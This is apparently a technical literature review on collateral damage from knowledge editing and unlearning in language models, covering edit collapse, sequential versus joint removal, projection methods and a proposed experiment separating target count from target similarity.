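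*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of failure separately. Averaged over five editing methods, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, changed 62.5% of the facts it should have changed but lost 64.7% of the facts it should have kept. AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge, caused the largest loss, 71.2%.

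### Slow forgetting, then collapse

Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. They took the edits from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, and never edited the same subject twice. Every ten edits or so, they checked whether earlier edits still held and how well the model did on four language tasks, including judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases.

At first, the damage grew slowly. Facts about similar subjects changed more often, and some earlier edits disappeared. Then the model collapsed. It lost almost all the earlier edits, new edits stopped working, and its scores on all four tasks fell to zero. When prompted to name the network that broadcast a talk show, a collapsed GPT-J repeated "CBS" over and over. With ROME, the collapse came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the facts. With MEMIT, it came after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and 4,000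 on GPT-2 XL.

Models edited with ROME and MEMIT collapsed for different reasons. With ROME, a single "disabling edit" could ruin the model, even when Gupta and colleagues made it first, on an unedited model. Such an edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. A longer list of edits is therefore riskier even if the edits don't interfere with one another, because it is more likely to include a disabling one. If one fact in 500 were disabling, a list of 100 would have an 18% chance of including at least one, and a list of 1,000 would have an 86% chance. With MEMIT, the edit that preceded the collapse did no such harm when made first, so the earlier edits must have contributed.

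*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to closely connected facts with edits to random ones. After 50 ROME edits, perplexity on facts unconnected to the targets had risen by 65 when the targets were closely connected and by 666 when they were random. But after 200 random edits, the rise was only 244. If damage simply accumulated, it would not shrink, so a few disabling edits may explain these results better than whether the targets were connected or random. With MEMIT, perplexity never changed by more than about 4 in either direction.

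### AlphaEdit and the approximate null space

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced null-space protection for language models, and SPEED applies the same protection to image generators. In theory, it leaves the outputs for protected knowledge unchanged. Another term in AlphaEdit's objective protects earlier edits.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the published scores after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. In the table, "new" is the percentage of edits for which the model rates the new answer above the old one. "Neighbours" is the percentage of questions about similar subjects for which it still rates the true answer above the edit's answer. Random guessing would score about 50% on both.

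| Edits | Llama 3 8B: new | Llama 3 8B: neighbours | GPT-J: new | GPT-J: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 | 15.7 | 83.4 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 99.8 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 | 97.8 | 62.2 |

After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit still seemed to work almost perfectly, but Llama had already lost half of its margin over chance on neighbours. After 5,000, both models were at chance on everything.

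GPT-J's recovery to 97.8% is suspicious. That score covers all 10,000 facts, so if the score on the first 5,000 had stayed at 48%, the average could not have exceeded 74%. Either a broken model regained thousands of lost facts or the test at 5,000 edits was faulty. Suresh and Hariharan do not resolve this. The decline in Llama's general ability is clearer, as its F1 score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when they scored well on individual facts, though a fault in the published code may be partly responsible.

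AlphaEdit's guarantee that edits will not disturb protected knowledge fails because its null space is only approximate. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that AlphaEdit estimates this space from a limited sample of keys. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how far the outputs for protected knowledge moved over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The shift kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no such guarantee.

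### From thousands of edits to hundreds of thousands

Newer methods allow many more edits before a model collapses. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) replaces strict protection with penalties for moving away from the original weights and outputs, and reports stable results up to 10,000 edits on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on longer sequences. The table gives its results for Llama 3 8B Instruct after 20,000 edits from either ZsRE (questions and answers) or FEVER (factual claims).

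| Method | ZsRE: edited facts | ZsRE: unrelated facts | FEVER: edited facts | FEVER: unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 26.3 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 49.5 | 95.4 | 67.1 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 48.2 | 97.9 | 69.2 |

AlphaEdit still worked on ZsRE after 20,000 edits but failed on FEVER. On another model, Mistral 7B, it scored zero on both. Even for one method, the number of edits that causes collapse depends on the dataset and the model.

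A higher score on unrelated facts does not prove that an edit did no damage. After editing with StableEdit, the model answered 69.2% of the unrelated FEVER questions correctly, up from almost none. The edits were about other subjects, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model these facts. More likely, it learned the form of answer that the test expects, and the resulting gain could hide a loss of knowledge.

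UltraEdit and StableEdit, Ma and colleagues' own method, both use a technique called lifelong normalisation. For each edit, these methods compute a gradient that shows how a layer's output should change. They subtract the average of all such gradients so far, rescale by their spread, and fit the weights with a penalty on large changes. Subtracting the average removes the part of the gradient that all the edits share, which makes related changes build up in the linear memory. Over 20,000 edits to GPT-J, successive updates stayed almost at right angles to one another.

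Early edits can help later ones. Ma and colleagues found that the second half of a sequence of edits went better when the first half came before it than when editing started halfway through. They attribute this to earlier edits giving the method a better estimate of the average and spread, so the weights may not have become easier to edit.

Their ablation is weaker evidence of protection than they suggest, because without normalisation the method hardly changed the model. Removing normalisation lowered Mistral's accuracy on edited facts from 78.9% to 39.1%, which they describe as a dramatic collapse. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, and the two models' scores on unrelated facts were almost identical.

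After 500,000 edits with StableEdit, Llama got 72.4% of edited facts correct, compared with 81.2% after 17,000 edits from the same collection. Scores on tests of broader language skills remained stable up to 30,000 edits, the longest sequence for which Ma and colleagues report them. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable editing scores up to 2 million edits but did not evaluate the edited models more broadly at that scale. Nobody yet knows how much general ability a model keeps after half a million edits.

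### Predicting which facts will change

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient shows how to change the weights to make the model more likely to give that fact's answer. The cosine between the two gradients, which they call GradSim, had a correlation of up to 0.85 with whether an edit carried over to related facts. But it had no significant correlation with changes in facts that should stay the same, so these results don't support using it to predict collateral damage.

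GradSim does help explain one kind of error. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. The edit's gradient was closer to the gradient for this wrong answer than to the gradient for "Arabic".

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, use the model's internal state instead. Their score, CLaRE, for facts i and j is

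CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where h is the activation at the end of the subject's name, taken from the last of the layers that matter most for recalling facts. This needs no gradients, so it is cheap enough to compare thousands of facts before any edit. Across five editing methods and three models, its rank correlation with the size of the change in other facts was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

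These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would work in practice. Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of changes, which makes the pairs easier to rank than a random sample. They also measured the size of each change regardless of whether the answer got better or worse. Still, a developer could use CLaRE to find facts to protect or test, including facts from other subject areas that a taxonomy would miss. CLaRE has so far been tried only on the effects of separate changes, as has Su and colleagues' predictor for language-model unlearning.

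Huang and colleagues found that wanted changes spread best to facts moderately close to the edited fact, whereas damage to other facts kept rising the closer they were to the edited one. Damage was also greater where the facts to be kept were crowded together.

Their method, joint neighbourhood optimisation, plans the new values for an edit and its related facts together before changing any weights. It minimises

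Σ(loss on new answer i) + α Σ(1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The second term discourages large changes, especially when a key is close to one that should stay the same (high dᵢ). The third keeps the new values of two facts similar if their keys are close (high sᵢⱼ). If the planned values still do not produce the right answers, the method does not make the edit.

On 839 edits to Llama 3 8B, the method scored 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 58.7% for the best alternative. It refused 3.7% of requests. Without refusals, it scored 66.5%, so better planning accounts for more than half of the gain. Without the second term, it scored 56.1%. Some of the damage to nearby facts was therefore avoidable, though more than a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same were still wrong.

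### Edits that share a subject

ROME and MEMIT compute a key from the subject alone, so all facts about one person have nearly the same key. If an edit changes what the matrix returns for "Prince" to add a sibling, the model also uses the new value when asked about his mother. This probably explains much of the poor relation specificity.

Later edits can also overwrite earlier ones. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with an average of 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. When they used MEMIT to make two edits to the same subject, the edits' keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit survived much less often than when the subjects differed.

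Duan and colleagues kept the total number of MEMIT edits to GPT-J the same but made one, two or three per subject. With more edits per subject, the edits interfered with one another and fewer succeeded. But the model's perplexity and its scores on neighbouring subjects, whose facts should have stayed the same, hardly changed.

Two edits conflict more directly when they give different answers to the same question. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether the model then gives the latest answer. Removals seldom conflict this way, because two requests to remove the same fact have the same intended result.

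### How far the comparison with removal holds

An edit supplies a replacement answer, so it is more like mapping a prohibited concept to an anchor than like gradient ascent. Its effects may also spread differently from those of unlearning. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found that editing tended to cause contradictions in related branches of knowledge, while unlearning tended to leave contradictions in the broader facts above the target.

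Edits also have to meet a weaker standard than removals. On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the model rates the new answer above the old one, even if the old one is still easy to recover. A developer removing hazardous knowledge has to make it hard to recover, so 20,000 successful edits are not equivalent to 20,000 removals.

Lifelong normalisation might not transfer well either. If every removal should lead to the same response, such as "I don't know", the component that all the updates share is part of what the developer wants. Subtracting this component could weaken the removals, though nobody seems to have tested this.

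Facts are much narrower than concepts. If removing one concept meant changing 200 facts, removing a hundred concepts would require 20,000 edits, which the newest methods can handle. But those edits would come in groups of 200 about the same subject or closely related ones, about 40 times as dense as in the benchmark from Duan and colleagues. If all 200 facts had to be removed, their shared key could be an advantage, because one change would affect them all. The shared key becomes a problem when the developer must remove some facts about a subject and keep the rest, such as removing a person's address but keeping their profession.

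## How damage grows with the count in language-model unlearning

If shared representations cause the damage, removing ten targets from a language model together should do about as much harm as removing them one after another, but the harm should differ if removals interfere with one another. Researchers have directly compared the two approaches and disagree about which does more harm.

### The same targets, together or in turn

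Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, removed four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Their method, JensUn++, trains a model to refuse questions about these topics and to answer everything else as before. When they removed the topics one after another, accuracy on retained facts fell by 1 to 3 points across three models. When they removed all four at once, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.6. But joint removal was sometimes less thorough, leaving up to 10% of the target facts recoverable, compared with about 3% for sequential removal. This difference may explain some of joint removal's small advantage in retained accuracy.

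*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* reports a much wider gap between joint and sequential removal. The researchers used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors that a model first learns through fine-tuning. They tuned the learning rates so that both approaches forgot the targets equally well, as measured by ROUGE, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. As the number of targets grew, the model's score on other material fell mildly with joint removal and steeply with sequential removal. They plot these scores but don't give the values.

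In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent to make GPT-Neo models forget 128 passages of text. Forgetting all 128 at once substantially lowered the average score on nine general language tests, but forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 hardly lowered it.

The stopping rule may explain why removing the groups in sequence did so little harm. Training on each group stopped once the model recalled it no better than text it had never seen, and later groups reached that point with much less training. This does not explain why joint removal was so harmful. A gradient averaged over 128 varied passages may mostly capture what they have in common, which is ordinary English.

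Sequential removal did little damage in the earlier test, but it did more in a longer one. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) applied the same gradient ascent to 320 passages in ten batches. On OPT 2.7B, which is similar in size to the largest GPT-Neo, average accuracy on the classification tests fell by more than 18%.

### Cascading degradation

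*Adaptive Localization* distinguishes two ways that damage can build up over a sequence of removals. In "accumulative decline", each removal does some harm and the harms add up. In "cascading degradation", earlier removals make later ones more harmful.

The second process starts when removing one group of authors weakens the model's knowledge of the next. The developer then applies the same procedure to this weakened knowledge and overshoots. In a simple yes-or-no classifier, the size of a gradient-ascent step on an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If earlier removals have lowered p from 0.9 to 0.5, the first step on that example is five times as large. The researchers prove that, in such a classifier, removing one dataset increases the weight changes caused by removing a second, closely related one.

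Researchers found that the probability a language model assigned to correct answers about later authors had dropped substantially before anyone tried to remove those authors. This was collateral damage, because the authors were still neighbours. Once they became targets, the same loss counted towards successful forgetting.

Removing five groups in sequence did more damage than removing each from a fresh copy of the model, and the gap widened with each task. On this measure, damage grew faster than additively.

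The table shows the score on other material for Phi-1.5, a small language model, as the researchers removed five groups of four authors. NPO and gradient ascent included training on a retain set. ALKN is the method the paper proposes.

| Method | Before | After 1 group | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
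| NPO | 0.524 | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| ALKN | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |

With NPO, the fifth group cost three times as much as the first, although the researchers halved the learning rate after every group.

The scale exaggerates this acceleration. The score is a harmonic mean of several measures, which drops quickly when any one gets close to zero. Suppose nine measures start at 0.6, and one falls to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The first fall lowers the harmonic mean by 0.03, and the second, equal fall lowers it by 0.08.

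Similarity between the targets also mattered. When the researchers alternated between news articles and Harry Potter books, removing a Potter book after news did less harm than removing two Potter books in a row. The standard methods then deteriorated sharply when they had to remove the next batch of news. This fits the linear memory, where related removals push in the same direction and unrelated ones partly cancel.

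### How ALKN limits the damage

ALKN first trains a copy of the model to know the target material better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Three additions adapt this to a sequence:

- Softer training goals for material that the model has already partly forgotten, which reduce overshooting.
- A mask that narrows the update to 30% of the weights. It favours weights that earlier removals did not use and whose change would not hurt the retain set.
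- A lower learning rate for weights that earlier removals changed heavily.

After unlearning five groups of authors, ALKN had lost 0.07 of its score, compared with 0.34 for NPO, at almost the same level of forgetting. Each of ALKN's three additions seems to help, but the ablations are hard to interpret because removing any one of them also made the model forget more. Without the softer goals, for example, the final score fell from 0.453 to 0.335, but ROUGE on the targets also fell, from 0.33 to 0.23. Some of the protection therefore comes from forgetting less.

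ALKN did less well on copyrighted books. After unlearning three Harry Potter books with ALKN, Llama 2 7B had lost about a third of its score on retained knowledge about the series and a quarter on general text. NPO with retain-set training had reduced both scores to zero by that point.

### Protecting earlier removals

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, focus on what a new removal does to earlier ones. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the forgetting loss for an earlier request i, and Δ a small change to the weights. To first order, the change leaves that earlier removal alone if

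⟨gᵢ, Δ⟩ = 0

If the product is positive, the forgetting loss rises and the old target starts to return. If it is negative, the model forgets the old target even more, which can further reduce its ability for no benefit.

Storing a gradient for every past request would take too much memory. However, in a layer with weight matrix W, an update ΔW meets the condition if ΔWx = 0 for every input x that the earlier forget sets produced there. Continual Orthogonal Projection stores the main directions of those inputs and removes them from each new update. SPEED uses the same algebra to protect retained concepts in image generators, whereas Continual Orthogonal Projection uses it to protect past removals. Other abilities benefit indirectly because the updates stop pushing along directions that are already damaged.

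Belieni and colleagues removed ten TOFU authors from Llama 3.2 1B in five requests. The original model scored 0.599 and had an "exact memorisation" of 0.97. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the target answers that the model predicts correctly.

| Method | After 1 request | After 3 | After 5 | Exact memorisation after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.288 | 0.159 | 0.30 |
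| Gradient ascent, projected | 0.526 | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.535 | 0.496 | 0.63 |
| NPO, projected | 0.575 | 0.560 | 0.532 | 0.56 |
| Refusal training | 0.562 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| Refusal training, projected | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.465 | 0.59 |
| O³ | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.576 | 0.84 |
| ALKN | 0.534 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

NPO gives the cleanest comparison, because the projected version kept more ability and also forgot more. Ordinary NPO lost 0.015 with the first request and an average of 0.022 with each of the next four. The projected version lost 0.024 with the first and 0.011 with each of the next four. The projection therefore didn't reduce the loss from the first removal but halved the loss from later ones, which is good evidence that interference contributes to the damage. The gain for gradient ascent is less convincing, because the projected version left twice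 as much of the target material in place.

Neither of the earlier methods designed for sequences of requests struck a good balance between removing content and preserving the model's score. O³, which uses a detector to decide when to switch on an added adapter, preserved the score but removed little. ALKN collapsed by the third request.

The results were less regular for real people, whom the model already knew from pretraining. Belieni and colleagues removed 20 people from Llama 3.2 3B on the RWKU benchmark, in five requests of four people each. With gradient ascent, the score fell to 0.004 after the fourth request and recovered to 0.366 after the fifth, so the edit had suppressed much of the ability rather than destroyed it. Projected NPO ended with the same score as ordinary NPO but removed more of the targeted knowledge. Most methods finished with a higher score than the original model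 because retain-set training used the same kind of questions as the test.

The projection also limits how many requests a model can handle. Each request can reserve up to 256 directions per layer. Most layers of Llama 3.2 1B take inputs with 2,048 dimensions, so eight requests at that maximum would leave no room for further changes. A developer could store fewer directions per request, but this would weaken the protection. Five requests were too few to reach this limit.

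### Hundreds of requests

*FIT to Forget* reports the rapid decline after 25 removals from a test of 100 requests using gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B. The paper's main tests go up to 300 requests and use invented examples of personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content.

The table shows "retain utility", which compares the edited model's performance on the retain set with that of a model that never learned the targets. A score of 1 means the two models perform equally well. Random guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, and the reference model scores 66.0%.

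| Method | After 60 requests | After 120 | After 180 | After 240 | After 300 | MMLU after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 62.2% |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 58.4% |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 62.2% |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 65.6% |

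With the better methods, damage slows as requests accumulate, whereas in the short TOFU sequences it accelerates. All of FIT's measurable damage occurred in the first 120 requests. ALKN lost 0.20 over the first 60 requests and only 0.18 over the next 240. Gradient ascent with retain-set training recovered nearly half of what it had lost. But the table has no results between 0 and 60 requests, where the worst methods collapsed, so it cannot show whether the damage accelerated before it slowed.

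FIT uses three techniques to limit the damage:

1. It skips parts of a request that closely resemble earlier ones, unless leaving them out noticeably changes the model's loss. "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike, but the model may need to forget both names.
2. It chooses a harsher or gentler unlearning method for each request, depending on how sensitive the model's loss is to that text.
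3. It updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for the request.

The second technique matters most. Without it, retain utility was 0.82 after 60 requests, close to the full method's 0.88, but fell to 0.07 after 300. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar drop over four batches of news articles. A weaker setting of its method kept more knowledge than the standard setting after the first batch (0.473 against 0.423) but far less after the fourth (0.061 against 0.410).

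ALKN's results also depend heavily on the setup. It kept most of its score over five requests in its own paper, lost all of it over five in Belieni and colleagues' test, and kept 0.62 over 300 in *FIT to Forget*. The models, data and tuning all differed, so no one can yet say how many requests ALKN can safely handle.

Larger models may lose utility more slowly. With plain gradient ascent, Qwen3 14B still had a retain utility of 0.68 after 60 requests and reached zero only by 180. *ICU-Bench* (2026) sets 100 forgetting tasks in a row for models that handle both images and text. It reports that methods effective on the current target often failed to keep earlier targets forgotten or to preserve other abilities.

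### Larger forget sets in one update

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared removing 50 facts from Llama 3 8B with removing 100. Removing 100 did more damage to nearby facts, though they show this only in a chart. Where possible, they stopped each run while the model still gave the same answers to at least 80% of questions about nearby facts, which could hide some of the growth in damage.

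In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, removing up to 32 passages in one update did little harm, but removing 128 did a lot. The kind of text also mattered a lot. With eight passages and ten rounds of training, removing emails lowered the average score on general tests by 0.4 points, compared with 4.5 points for patent descriptions.

The size of a forget set is a poor measure of how many concepts it covers. Ren and colleagues describe research in which unlearning a random 5% of a forget set worked about as well as unlearning all of it. If 500 passages cover one subject, most may add little to either the forgetting or the damage. A hundred facts about unrelated people are closer to a hundred separate concepts.

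### Several hazardous fields at once

WMDP, the 2024 benchmark behind the biology tests in RippleBench, has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It would be well suited to testing how damage grows as a developer removes one, two or three fields, but nobody seems to have published such a test. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) treats the three fields as separate targets. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports results for biology and cybersecurity and checks for damage on MMLU topics similar to them. This is better than testing on all of MMLU, but it does not show how much removing the second field added to the damage.

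Counting fields is ambiguous. Rinberg and colleagues drew 584 topics from the biology questions alone, so "hazardous biology" is one entry on a policy list, but removing it could mean removing hundreds of topics from the model.

### Neighbours that general scores miss

Most of the scores in these studies come from general tests or from retained items chosen without regard to their distance from a target. Peleg and colleagues measured accuracy at several distances and found large differences. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B after all four topics were removed one after another. The "closest" facts, such as the date of Challenger's first flight, concern the same people and things as the prohibited topic but fall outside it. The first column gives the share of target facts that the model could still produce in response to at least one form of question.

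| Method | Target facts still known | Closest facts | Distant facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 44.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GradDiff | 38.0 | 17.3 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 24.0 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| JensUn | 14.0 | 25.3 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 38.7 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

GradDiff cut the model's accuracy on the closest facts by more than half but lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. Wei and colleagues found that after one form of gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B gave the same answers as before to only 26% of questions about nearby facts, while its MMLU score did not change. The small loss on MMLU after 300 requests in *FIT to Forget* is therefore weak evidence that neighbouring knowledge survived.

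Peleg and colleagues' results also show how weaker removal can hide growth in damage. GradDiff removed four topics much less thoroughly than it removed the Challenger topic alone, leaving 38% of the target facts in the model rather than 4%. Accuracy on retained facts fell by 5.8 points after all four topics and by 5.9 points after Challenger alone, so the damage seems not to have grown, although the two tests used different questions.

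### Refusals as the list of topics grows

Refusal training could cause a different kind of damage, in which the model declines harmless questions that resemble prohibited ones. No one seems to have lengthened a list of prohibited topics and counted these wrongful refusals at each step.

The closest evidence is Belieni and colleagues' test of refusal training on TOFU. The score on other material fell from 0.562 after the first request to 0.248 after the second and 0.040 after the third. The model could still predict about half of the tokens in the target answers when given the preceding ones, but its own answers had almost no overlap with the correct ones. This pattern would fit a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to nearly everything. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) also found that refusal training on TOFU deteriorated significantly over successive steps,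 which eventually removed 90% of TOFU's authors.

The spread may depend on how clearly the training data distinguish prohibited questions from permitted ones. TOFU's prohibited and permitted questions have the same form and differ mainly in the author's name. In Belieni and colleagues' test on questions about real people, refusal training did not collapse. JensUn++, also a refusal method, did little harm over four topics. Its training pairs each prohibited question with a permitted one in the same style and includes harmless questions that use words from the prohibited topic.

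Those words can also cause problems. When Peleg and colleagues trained models without such examples, most methods failed a spelling question about the word "Challenger". RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but ignored the word in lower case. Each topic added to a list brings more names and ordinary words that could trigger a misplaced refusal. The usual scores would not reveal this, because they count a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

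## An experiment that separates count from similarity and strength of removal

Plotting damage against the number of removed concepts could help decide between the three explanations if nothing else varied. In most published experiments, longer lists of concepts also differ in how similar the concepts are, how thoroughly the method removes them, how much training the model gets and what the method protects.

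### What else changes with the count

When a method erases each concept less strongly as the list grows, collateral damage seems to level off. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, the method removed Mickey Mouse less strongly when it removed other characters at the same time. Weak erasure can look very safe if judged by its effect on nearby concepts. When Zhang and colleagues mapped a target to a near-synonym, such as "cat" to "kitten", nearby concepts lost only about 1%, but about 96% of the target survived.

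To avoid this bias, a tester can tune every edit until the same small share of target material, say 5%, is still recoverable. The check has to include variants and indirect prompts, since Saha and colleagues found that variants often survive. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* matched forgetting by tuning learning rates. Blending the weights from before and after unlearning takes less compute, because it weakens a finished edit without repeating it. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) uses blending to equalise retained ability before comparing removal, whereas the tester here would equalise removal before comparing damage.

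Training time can bias the curve either way. If every target gets the same number of steps, a hundred targets require a hundred times as much training as one, and the model may drift because of the extra training. If the developer fixes the total instead, each target gets less training and the erasure may be weaker. The control is a run with the same amount of training on retained material and no targets. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*, included such a run when they deleted 50 individual training images, one after another, from a generator of faces. The control run ended with an FID of 20.4, compared with 31.5 for an existing deletion method and 25.5 for their own, so only the differences from the control, about 11 and 5 points, can be due to the deletions.

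As the list grows, developers often enlarge the retained set or give it more weight, which tends to flatten the curve. Sequential removal also repeats the retain-set training with every request, which gives it an advantage over joint removal. A fair test uses the same retained set and weight at every N, gives both approaches the same total retain-set training, and leaves the test concepts out of the retained set.

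Later removals may also do little damage if the list moves from famous targets to obscure ones, because the model knew little about the obscure ones to begin with. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks for models that handle images and text failed to teach the models the invented identities they were later meant to forget. Testers should therefore use only targets that the original model knows, and remove them in random order.

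### Why the make-up of a list matters

Similarity among the targets is the hardest of these factors to control. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied it by sorting factual questions into seven topics. They kept one topic as the retain set and made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn each of the other six separately. For each forget set, they measured how much the model's internal activations varied between questions. Across topics, this variance had a correlation of −0.71 with the ability that remained after unlearning, so more varied sets tended to do more damage. The model's confidence in the target answers had almost no correlation with the loss of ability (−0.02). If the first correlation is based on only seven topics, it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 0.75 in magnitude.

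They then changed the sets to be unlearned, using an outlier-detection program to leave out the 10% of questions with the most unusual activations. For comparison, they left out a random 10% instead. The table shows results after ten rounds of gradient ascent. The first two columns measure overlap with the correct answer, and "utility" combines the probabilities of correct answers on several sets of retained questions.

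| Questions unlearned | Target answers | Related answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| All | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| 90%, without outliers | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

Dropping the outliers reduced the loss of utility by two thirds, while dropping random questions hardly helped. The number of questions was the same in both cases, so the difference came from which questions were in the set. The model forgot most of the dropped outliers anyway, with overlap on those questions falling from 1.00 to 0.05. Related answers benefited much less. Utility is also a harmonic mean, which exaggerates differences near zero.

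A comparison after a fixed number of rounds can also mislead, because some edits cause forgetting faster than others. Patil and colleagues therefore plotted retained ability against forgetting throughout training and measured the area under the curve. For related answers, the area was 0.568 with all the questions, 0.558 with a random 90% of them and 0.608 without the outliers.

Su and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their forget sets were all the same size, and their model predicted more damage relative to the forgetting achieved when the passages in a set were more alike. They measured similarity between texts rather than between the target model's activations, and they estimated its effect alongside dozens of overlapping features, which can make the direction of any one effect unreliable. In the linear memory, dissimilar targets do more damage than near-copies when every target is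 equally close to the neighbour, which is consistent with *UPCORE*. In practice, a tight cluster of targets may also be closer to its neighbours, so an experiment has to vary the targets' similarity to each other separately from their closeness to neighbours.

### A worked design

The experiment uses ten categories, such as birds, rivers and composers, with 100 targets in each. A clustered list contains all 100 targets from one category, and a spread list contains ten from each. This gives ten random lists of each kind, with every target in one clustered list and one spread list. The tester measures damage at N = 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A language model suits this design better than an image generator, because few categories contain 100 things that a generator can draw reliably.

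Each category also has the same ten kept siblings at every N. The table shows what the model has lost around each category.

| List | Erased siblings | Erased concepts from other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered, N = 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Spread, N = 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Clustered, N = 100 | 100 | 0 |

Comparing the clustered list at 10 with the spread list at 100 shows how much 90 removals from other categories add to the collateral damage. Comparing the two lists at 100 shows the effect of clustering at the same count. If one spread list uses the first ten targets from every clustered list, the first two rows also share the same ten erased siblings.

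The tester removes every list both jointly and sequentially, using at least three methods that work in different ways. The tester runs each sequential list in several orders, because earlier work reviewed by Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that both the make-up and the order of requests affect the result. Targets are shuffled only within each interval between measuring points, so the model has lost the same ten targets at N = 10 whatever the order. Repeating one order with a new random seed shows how much results vary by chance. In the tests by Jeong and colleagues, one method had an average FID of 38.8 over three random sets and orders, with a standard deviation of 31.1, so a single run could have been misleading.

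The test set has four distance bands, built from the category tree: siblings, cousins, more distant relatives and unrelated concepts. Each band has 100 concepts, with 20 questions each. The methods are allowed to protect other members of the ten categories, but not the test concepts. The supertypes need separate scores because there are only ten.

### The additive baseline and its limits

The tester also removes each of the 1,000 targets alone from a fresh copy of the model, at the same erasure strength. For any list,

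interaction = observed damage − sum of the damage from each target alone

A positive interaction means the removals do more damage together than separately, and a negative one means they do less. The baseline already accounts for a longer spread list reaching more of the test concepts.

Accuracy stops falling once the model is guessing, so a long list of prohibited concepts can show a negative interaction even if the removals do not affect one another.

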